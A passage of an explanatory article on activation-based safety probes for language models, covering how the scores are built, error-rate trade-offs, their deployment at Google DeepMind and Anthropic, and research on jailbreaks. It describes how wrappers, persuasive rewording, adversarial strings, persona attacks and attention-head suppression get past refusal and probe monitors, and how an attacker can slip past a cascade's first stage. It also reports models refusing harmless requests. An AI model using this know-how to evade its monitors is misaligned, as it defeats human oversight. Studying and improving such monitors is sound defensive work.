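# Safety Scores from a Language Model's Internal Activations: How to Build One and What It Can Certify

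## What a safety score is and where it is used

A safety score is a single number, computed from a large language model's internal activations, that developers read as a sign that a prompt is harmful or that the model will refuse it. These activations are the vectors the model produces while processing text, whereas an ordinary content filter works from the text itself. Researchers first used such measurements to study what information a model represents, and more recently companies have turned them into monitors. In January 2026, Google DeepMind staff described scores built to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic staff described scores built to detect requests to Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

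### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. The layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

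vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + output of layer ℓ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the most recent token into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token and repeats.

A prompt therefore produces a grid of hidden states, one per token per layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each, so a 200-token prompt yields 16,000 vectors. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt.

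Most scores use a small part of this grid. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used only layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead joined the hidden states of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector.

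### From a vector to a number

The simplest way to get a number from a hidden state is to take its dot product with a direction, a unit vector along which some property is thought to vary. This number is the projection of the hidden state onto the direction. In a toy model with three dimensions, a hidden state of (2, −1, 3) and a "harmfulness" direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a projection of 2×0.6 + (−1)×0 + 3×0.8 = 3.6. A hidden state that points the opposite way has a negative projection.

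A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels while the model itself stays fixed. The linear version computes

score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically this is close to a projection, since w·h is the projection of h onto the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. What differs is where the vector comes from: training chooses w so as to separate the labelled examples. The output looks like a probability, but nothing guarantees that it behaves like one. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, and when they had to pick out the uncertain cases they took those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

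A prompt has many tokens and therefore many hidden states, so a score also needs a rule for combining them into one result, such as averaging the hidden states or keeping the highest per-token score.

### From a number to an alarm

An alarm needs a threshold, the score above which the system flags a prompt. The table gives invented scores for ten invented prompts, four of which are requests for something harmful.

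| Prompt | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware aimed at a hospital | yes | 4.1 |
| How do I kill a process that won't quit? | no | 3.3 |
| Give me steps for making a nerve agent | yes | 2.9 |
| Draft an email that impersonates a bank | yes | 2.4 |
| Explain how a famous data breach happened | no | 1.8 |
| Write a story in which a chemist recites a nerve-agent recipe | yes | 1.2 |
| Check my login code for security holes | no | 0.6 |
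| Summarise this chapter on the First World War | no | 0.1 |
| Suggest a name for my cat | no | −0.7 |
| Convert three cups of flour to grams | no | −1.5 |

At a threshold of 2.0, the system flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the six benign prompts, the question about killing a process. The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate) is therefore 3/4, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Together, these two rates make up the operating point. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 raises the detection rate to 100%, because the system now catches the nerve-agent story, but it also doubles the false-positive rate to about 33%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 eliminates the false positives but reduces the detection rate to 25%.

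AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Four harmful and six benign prompts make 24 pairs. The ransomware prompt outscores all six benign prompts, the nerve-agent and bank prompts outscore five each, and the story outscores four. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would get 1.0.

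### Ranking, raising an alarm, certifying

People want a safety score to rank prompts, trigger an alarm at a known error rate, and support a claim about safety. They often assume that a score that does one of these well also does another well.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks examples. In their workshop abstract, McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes on data unlike the training set. But at a threshold that flags 1% of the low-stakes examples, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

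The gap arises because AUROC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates too high for use in any product. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason, and in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* they use a variant that gives more weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The problem is worse when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful. An alarm that detects 43% of harmful prompts and has a 1% false-positive rate would flag 43 of them, along with about 10,000 benign prompts.

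Certifying safety requires more than a good alarm. A developer who cites a low score as evidence that a prompt is safe, or a set of scores as evidence that a model is safe, is generalizing from labelled test prompts to unlabelled ones, some of which will come from attackers trying to defeat the monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that, on fixed test sets, their probes perform comparably to classifiers that need much more compute, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. What a score can certify also depends on what the probe was trained to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, which include requests for medical or investment advice. Even a perfect detector of that category would flag many legitimate prompts, and the absence of a flag would not show that the model will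 refuse anything.

### Why developers read the inside of the model

The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation. It reuses hidden states that the monitored model has already computed, while a monitor that reads the conversation with a second language model has to run that model on every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for which they assume 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions. At one multiplication and one addition per number, a probe across all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B over the same token takes roughly 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues put the saving at more than 10,000-fold, and McKenzie and colleagues at a million-fold. The ratio depends on what is compared, but by any of these figures the probe adds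 very little computation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of separate classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts about biological weapons, along with harmless ones, and found them about as accurate as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. A later probe by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did much better. It almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, who were hired to break the safeguards. But it also flagged more benign scientific requests, which is a significant defect in a monitor for chemistry and biology.

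A second reason is that the score can be ready before the answer begins. The model computes the prompt's hidden states before it produces any of its answer, so a system can use the score to block the answer from starting. Scoring can also continue during the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a probe on the output can return its result while the model is generating each token, whereas a standalone classifier would lag by at least one pass through its own network.

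Probes also seem to make different mistakes from text classifiers. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared rankings of the same jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and averaging the probe and classifier scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic also describes internal probes as harder to fool, arguing that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This may be right, but the published evidence is thin. The extensive red-teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* targeted the probe and classifier together, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test their probes against attackers trying to fool them.

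### Uses and deployment

The most direct use is as an input filter. The system scores the prompt, and if the score passes the threshold, it blocks the request or takes some other protective step. Kramár and colleagues studied only this use, and their probes never score the model's answers.

More often, developers use the score as the first stage of a cascade, in which a flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. A false alarm then uses some extra computation and the user may never notice it, so the threshold can be much lower. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the total computation as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. In their illustrative example, a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and sends 5% of prompts to a classifier that uses 25%, for a total of 0.1 + 0.05 ×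 25, or 1.35%. They also point out that an attacker can avoid the second stage by getting the first to score a prompt as clearly harmless.

The oldest use is measurement in research. Kramár and colleagues trace probing to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the layers of fixed networks to find out what information each layer made available. Researchers using scores this way don't need a threshold and may only want a good ranking.

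Most public information about deployment comes from companies describing their own products. Kramár and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, write that their findings "informed" the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates they report come from experiments on cyber-misuse prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from the deployed product.

Anthropic has released more detail about its system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system decides the outcome using a weighted average of the two scores. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's blog post calls this month a deployment, but the paper calls it a "shadow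 deployment", which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the result.

Anthropic presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, which nobody had sorted into harmful and benign. If harmful queries are very rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, so the number works as a rough ceiling. It doesn't measure the detection rate. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that system is a little under a third, and a cascade without any probe refused only 0.036%. The reasons for adding the probe are that the system needs about an eighth of that cascade's compute and had fewer serious vulnerabilities per red-teaming attempt.

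Anthropic has since begun using probes to defend against cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February, at the release of Claude Opus 4.6, that the company was deploying them to flag potential misuse in real time. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card (the developer's own report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists probe classifiers that monitor three categories of cyber use. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the same two-stage design for Claude Opus 5, with a probe on all traffic followed by a language-model classifier.

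Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the company chose an operating point with a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign requests. The card's executive summary does not specify whether those classifiers read activations or text, but the tradeoff is the same as in the table above, where lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 caught the last harmful prompt and blocked a second harmless one.

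## Deciding what the score should measure: harmful intent, refusal or harmful outcome

Whether an alarm counts as a detection or a false positive depends on what the developer wants to detect. The table of invented prompts labeled each prompt by harmful intent, a property of the prompt that records whether it asks for something harmful. A developer might instead want to predict a property of the response, either whether the model will refuse or whether it will produce harmful content (a harmful outcome). The choice matters because models sometimes answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and developers use monitors because of such failures.

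### Three targets, three kinds of label

Harmful intent, refusal and harmful outcome don't always coincide, even without an attacker. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Llama-3 8B how to "strangle options" to make money. The model refused, although a strangle is a common options trade. Models also comply with some plainly worded harmful requests. And a model can fail to refuse without doing any harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tried an attack that splits a request into pieces. Qwen1.5 14B often just repeated the harmful question, so they dropped that attack from their analysis of the model.

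Each target needs its own labels. To label harmful intent, someone reads the prompt and classifies it without running a model, so the label is the same whichever model receives the prompt. To label refusal, the researcher runs the model and checks the response, often just by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". To label a harmful outcome, the researcher runs the model and asks a judge, usually another language model, whether the response is harmful. Refusal and outcome labels hold only for one model under one set of generation settings, and outcome labels also depend on the judge.

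An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, an August 2026 preprint, Luo, Deng and colleagues ran one attack method against Llama-3.1 8B and had two judges label the same responses. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled 94% of the attacks as successful, while Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model with a stricter rubric, labeled 26% as successful.

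The same preprint distinguishes three claims that a developer might make for a score, each of which needs its own evidence. Construct validity means that the score correctly ranks prompts by the property it was built to measure, for example by placing harmful prompts above benign ones. Outcome validity means that it correctly ranks prompts by what a named model will do, as decided by a named judge. Decision validity means that a threshold keeps the error rates it had when the developer chose it.

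### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Before a chat model receives a user's instruction, the software puts it into a template that adds a few fixed tokens before and after it. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the instruction with the hidden state at the last token of the template. The hidden state at either position can reflect the whole request. They studied Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B.

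The researchers first saw a difference when they deleted the closing template tokens. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3%, and Llama-2's from 100% to 85.3%. The requests had not changed, so part of the refusal seems to form only when the model processes those tokens.

To find out what each position encodes, they averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless prompts that it accepted. For a new prompt with hidden state h, they computed

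s = cos(h, average of refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless prompts)

where cos is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive s means that the prompt lies nearer to the refused harmful group. These two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so they can't show which of the two drives the score. The informative cases are the exceptions: harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last instruction token, the exceptions on average fell in with the prompts that matched them in harmfulness. At the last template token, they fell in with the prompts that had met the same response. In Llama-2 this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

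The comparison is weakened by a difference in the accepted harmful prompts used at the two positions. For the instruction token, the researchers could use requests that the model accepted once the closing template tokens were removed. With the template in place, the models refused almost everything in two of the datasets, so the researchers used a third, which includes some categories that models often accept. If those requests are milder, they would lie closer to the harmless group for that reason alone. The refused harmless prompts don't obviously have this problem, and they show the same reversal.

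The steering experiments are better evidence because they intervene in the model, adding a direction to its hidden states while it runs. The researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. Llama-3 refused harmless prompts 94% of the time when the harmfulness direction was added at its best layer, and 100% of the time when the refusal direction was added. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. The two directions are still quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama-2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused prompts and −0.14 for accepted ones.

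Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite replies. They added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Harmless prompts normally got a "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these replies to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced a "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

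This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects in these models. It is weaker evidence that the model has a "belief" about harm, the word Zhao and colleagues use for their scores, because the experiment shows only that a vector changes the answer to a question about harm. The refusal direction may simply push the model toward negative replies of any kind, since subtracting it from harmless prompts tended to produce "Certainly".

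The harmfulness signal also varies more across kinds of harm than the refusal signal does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. A single intent score may therefore fit some kinds of harm better than others, even on a model where one refusal score works for all of them.

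### What attacks and fine-tuning change

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse. Some carried a string of machine-optimized characters, some had a jailbreak wrapper (text placed around a harmful request to get the model to comply), and some reworded the request to make it more persuasive. The refusal score generally turned negative with the strings and wrappers, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero, which is plausible because rewording changes the request, while a wrapper leaves it intact.

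They turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which averages s over all layers and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table gives the share of prompts it classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3's result in brackets. The model accepted every harmful prompt in the table.

| Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
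|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with persuasive rewording | 41.6% (0%) | 65.0% (6.8%) | 75.0% (17.8%) |
| Harmful, inside a wrapper | 100% (76.0%) | 100% (50.0%) | 53.5% (91.4%) |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 93.9% (45.5%) | 59.3% (37.3%) | 54.6% (59.4%) |
| Harmless, but refused by the model | 100% (84.4%) | 78.5% (50.0%) | 91.6% (50.0%) |

The third row matters most for choosing a target because it covers the cases where refusal has failed, which is where an intent score would be most useful. On two of the three models, the score missed more than 40% of these cases. So the harmfulness signal is often still present when refusal fails, but not reliably. The researchers note that the detector can fail on prompts unlike its examples, and that their results may not hold for models larger than 8 billion parameters.

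Fine-tuning separates intent from refusal more sharply. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, yet the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed. A monitor for intent could therefore keep working after someone has trained away a model's refusals, but a high intent score does not indicate that the model will refuse. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. If the refusal score also barely changed while the model stopped refusing, it was no longer tracking refusal, and a developer would have to retest it after any fine-tuning.

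### Whether an intent score picks out the attacks that succeed

Latent Guard flagged many successful attacks, but that experiment included no failed attacks for comparison. Luo and colleagues asked whether a score can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. This matters for a filter because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway prevents no harm.

Their main score uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, rather than hidden states. The method inserts three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt and measures how much attention the final input token gives them in 20 selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. A tree-based classifier, trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts, turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The fixed place solves a problem with ordinary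 attention scores, where a wrapper changes both the text and the location of the measurement. The score works well at its stated task, reaching an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts from the same dataset with all heads included.

The experiment used 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Each goal appeared once in plain form and once inside one of five wrappers, making 400 prompts. Because benign goals got the same wrappers, the score could not do well just by detecting a wrapper. Llama-3.1 8B then generated responses to the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged them.

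Wrapping raised the share of harmful goals that led to harmful content from 0.05 to 0.27. It also made the score worse at separating harmful prompts from benign ones, lowering the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The effects that Luo and colleagues report imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful prompts by about 0.22 and raised that of benign prompts by about 0.03.

Of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The outcome AUROC, which compares these two groups, was 0.220. This is well below 0.5, so the score tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones. The reversal also appeared without the wrappers. Among the plain harmful prompts, the outcome AUROC was 0.128, although only five of those prompts succeeded.

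The researchers also tested the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts; it flagged 5.7% of a separate benign set. The filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). A threshold that flagged 11.1% of benign prompts stopped 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

This filter still reduced the number of harmful outcomes from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have while blocking the same number of benign prompts. Luo and colleagues attribute only 24% of the successful attacks that got through to the reversed ranking. They attribute 53% to prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and 23% to the general drop in scores caused by wrapping. They also report that, in a pool with no benign prompts, the share of admitted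 prompts leading to harm rose from 27% to 35.4%, which is 8.4 percentage points higher than under random blocking. When they added an equal number of wrapped benign prompts, that excess shrank to 0.7 points.

Much of the reversal could have an ordinary explanation. More blatant requests score higher and are more likely to be refused, so the attacks that succeed are disproportionately mild-looking ones with low scores. A simulation in the preprint's appendix supports this explanation. It counted an attack as successful only if its overall score fell below a cutoff, and this rule was enough to make attention heads that ranked intent well rank success badly. This accounted for most of the pattern across the model's 1,024 heads, though perhaps not all of it.

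Reversing the intent score, which turns 0.220 into 0.780, works only among prompts already known to be harmful. In ordinary traffic, the prompts with the lowest intent scores are mostly benign.

The information needed to predict success does seem to be present before the model answers. A new classifier trained on the same attention measurements, with success as the label, had an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful prompts. None of the test goals appeared in its training data. A baseline given each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower, so the classifier seems to have learned more than which wrappers tend to work. With one type of wrapper held out of training, the AUROC was 0.875. On WildJailbreak, a dataset of more natural attacks, the same procedure gave only 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple model based on word frequencies.

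### How hidden-state scores fared

In their appendix, Luo and colleagues test one score that does come from hidden states, adapted from a published detector called HiddenDetect. At each layer, the method converts the final token's hidden state into scores for possible next words, then compares the scores of eight words typical of refusals with those of six typical of agreement. A classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts combines the results across layers. Luo and colleagues list several differences from the original, which was built for models that also process images, so their result doesn't establish how well HiddenDetect itself works.

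| Score | Intent AUROC, plain prompts | Intent AUROC, wrapped prompts | Outcome AUROC, wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main score (attention to inserted vectors) | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Hidden-state score (refusal and agreement words) | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads the prompt's text) | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

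The hidden-state score shows the same reversal, with a 95% interval from 0.126 to 0.383. This result is easier to explain, because a score built from refusal words should be high when the model is about to refuse, and a refused attack fails. The main score may work partly in the same way, because it also reads the final position of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. A harmfulness score read at the last instruction token might behave differently, but this experiment didn't include one. It also didn't give an outcome AUROC for projection onto a refusal direction, one of the simplest and most common safety scores. So the evidence against hidden-state scores as predictors of attack success comes from one adapted method on one model.

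### What 27 successes can show

The 95% interval around the main result runs from 0.109 to 0.343, well below 0.5, so the reversal on these prompts is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The filter's result is even less precise. With only 27 successes, each one accounts for 3.7 percentage points. The measured gap between the two blocking rates is 27.7 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8.8 to 44.8.

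The successes are also concentrated in two of the five wrappers, which produced 21 of the 27. The other three produced two each. If prompts in those two wrappers also tend to score low, part of the reversal reflects differences between wrappers rather than between individual requests. Comparing prompts only within each wrapper moves the outcome AUROC to 0.333, and using only those two wrappers gives 0.313, with an interval that reaches 0.503. The reversal is weaker under these checks but doesn't disappear. When Qwen3-14B was the judge instead, it accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, and the outcome AUROC was still 0.220.

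Luo and colleagues write that the reversal persists across three models and seven types of attack, but their figures support a somewhat weaker claim. On Mistral 7B, which complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, the outcome AUROC was 0.491, no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.163, but that figure is based on only ten successes. In the tests with stronger attacks, two of the seven types had an AUROC of about 0.48 when Llama Guard was the judge. Across 23 combinations of model, attack and judge, 12 intervals lie wholly below 0.5 and none lies above it. But the combinations reuse the same 200 goals, and the researchers estimate that all 23 together provide about as much information as 2.5 independent experiments. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, 133 of them successful, the main score's outcome AUROC was 0.359.

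One clear counterexample in the preprint is enough to show that a high AUROC for intent does not guarantee an outcome AUROC above 0.5. The preprint doesn't establish how often intent scores will rank successful attacks last, especially on larger models, and its tests under distribution shift cover only intent.

### Whether a successful attack erases the harm signal

An intent score can catch a successful attack only if some sign of harm remains in the activations, and published findings on this appear to conflict. Ball and colleagues found that successful attacks suppress the harm signal, while Yin, Han and Li found that part of it persists (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026, ICML oral).

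Ball and colleagues tested 25 types of attack on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. They derived a harmfulness vector by comparing the hidden states for each request and for a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words, taken at the tag that ends the instruction. Successful attacks lowered the similarity between the prompt and this vector, most in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. Larger drops did not consistently go with more successful attacks. Hiding the request among unrelated tasks caused the largest drop but was not the most successful method, while an attack that assigns the model an evil persona worked 96.9% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B with a smaller drop. The researchers call their evidence correlational. The peer-reviewed version, published at the EACL conference in March 2026, keeps the main finding.

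Yin and colleagues studied individual attention heads in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. They paired each plain request with its attacked version and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the first and complied with the second. This left 176 and 378 pairs, respectively, out of roughly 10,000 attack samples. They then traced a refusal direction in a middle layer back through the model's weights to find how much each head contributes to it. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less under attack. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more, and a larger group contributed about the same amount.

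The first group can account for successful attacks. When the researchers suppressed eight of those heads on plain harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from about 0% to 95% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2. When they suppressed about 20 random heads instead, the share reached only 4% and 10.2%, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways.

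The two groups disagree mostly because they measured different things. Ball's group measured the whole hidden state, which is a running sum, and Yin's group measured the contributions of single heads to that sum. A total can fall while some of its parts hold steady or grow, and the figures from Yin's group show this. In the middle layers, the average strength of the signal fell by 44% on Llama-2 (from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack) and by 28% on Llama-3 (from 0.0086 to 0.0062).

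Where the score is measured also matters. According to Zhao and colleagues, the end of the template mainly carries refusal, so a drop there may only mean that the model is about to comply, as it is in every successful attack. Ball and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis with a vector averaged over all tokens of the instruction. They again found a drop, though it was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. At least some attacks therefore seem likely to suppress the harm signal itself, which fits the finding that persuasive rewording lowers the harmfulness score.

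It's not clear that the signals that persist represent harm, because Yin and colleagues started from a refusal direction, despite the paper's title. The heads that grew stronger also did so mainly in response to the attack's own text, and the original harmful words affected them about as much as they affected the suppressed heads. The strengthened heads might therefore be partly detecting the presence of an attack. Putting a benign request inside the same wrapper would test this, but the comparison of heads used only plain benign prompts, whereas Luo's experiment wrapped both harmful and benign prompts.

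The researchers also used the signals that separate harmful from benign prompts to build a detector without training a classifier. Its average F1 score on ten datasets, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.888 for Llama-3 and 0.752 for Llama-2. The labels describe the input, so the result supports construct validity but doesn't show whether the detector ranks successful attacks above failed ones.

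### Training a score on success

If the score should measure whether an attack succeeds, success is the natural training label. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (EMNLP workshop, 2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained probes to predict success from the hidden state of the prompt's final token. To get the labels, they applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, collected responses from five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and labelled the responses with the HarmBench benchmark's automatic judge.

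On attack methods that also appeared in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the method, since some methods succeeded much more often than others. On Llama-3.1 8B, the median success rate was 4% and the maximum was 40%.

The probes did much worse on new attack methods. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. Accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70% and often below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt.

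This result does not necessarily contradict the AUROC of 0.875 that Luo and colleagues obtained on a held-out wrapper, also with Llama-3.1 8B, because they tested a narrower range of attacks. Their five wrappers were all fixed templates around the same 100 goals, whereas the 35 methods included very different techniques, such as altered spelling and long series of examples. Luo and colleagues make no claim about transfer between such different attacks.

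This finding is also in some tension with Ball and colleagues, who argue that attacks share a common component. For each type of attack, they computed the average change it makes to the hidden state and subtracted this vector while the model processed other attacks that had succeeded. On average, no more than 14% of those attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Both findings could be true, because subtracting a vector might restore refusal and stop many kinds of attack even if the vector carries no information about which attacks would have succeeded.

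The poor transfer is a serious drawback for a deployed monitor, because attackers can choose a method the developer has never seen. Outcome labels also become outdated when the model changes, and they are hard to collect for a well-defended model. In Yin's study, only 2% to 3% of the attack samples qualified as successes against refused requests. An intent score avoids both labeling problems and suits a developer who wants to block or escalate harmful requests regardless of how the model would respond. But a developer who wants to claim that the score catches successful attacks has to generate responses from the protected model and test the score against them.

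| Target | Source of the label | Claim that the label can support |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | A person or a dataset classifies the prompt; no model runs | The score ranks harmful requests above benign ones, for the kinds of prompt tested. The label supports no prediction of how a model will respond. |
| Refusal | The model responds, and a phrase search or a classifier decides whether it declined | The score predicts whether this model declines, with this template and these settings. The label does not show that a refused prompt was harmful or that an accepted one led to harm. |
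| Harmful outcome | The model responds, and a named judge decides whether the response is harmful | The score ranks successful attacks above failed ones, for this model, these settings, this judge and the types of attack tested. |

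## Building the score by projecting onto a direction

The simplest score, called difference-in-means, uses the average hidden state of the prompts labeled harmful and the average hidden state of those labeled harmless. It measures how far a new prompt's hidden state lies along the line from the harmless average to the harmful one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, peer-reviewed at NeurIPS 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and many later studies of refusal follow its procedure.

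### From two sets of prompts to a score

1. Collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. The harmful ones came from public safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
3. Average the saved hidden states within each set, which gives two vectors, μ_harmful and μ_harmless.
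4. Subtract one from the other and divide by the length of the result, which gives a unit vector: r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|.
5. For a new prompt, take the hidden state h at the same layer and token and compute s = h·r.

In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this projection as a harm score in SENTINEL, a defence that runs while the model is answering. SENTINEL extracts passages from the prompt and the unfinished answer that match in meaning, projects each passage's hidden state onto r, and averages the results. If the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for benign text, SENTINEL stops the answer. They report that attacks succeed about 5% of the time or less, but this rate is for the whole system, so it is weak evidence of how well the projection works alone.

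The labels determine what r can represent. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Both studies call the result a refusal direction. The two comparisons give similar groups when a model refuses nearly everything harmful and little else. They differ on harmful prompts that the model does not refuse and harmless prompts that it does, which Zhao and colleagues used to separate harmfulness from refusal.

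Subtracting the averages also keeps any other differences between the two sets. The harmful prompts in Arditi's study include requests to write a computer virus and to cheat in online exams, while the harmless ones include requests to rewrite a sentence and to draft a Memorial Day speech. These prompts differ in subject as well as harm, so r will contain some of both differences. Ball and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless rewrites, which reduces this problem.

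### A worked example in two dimensions

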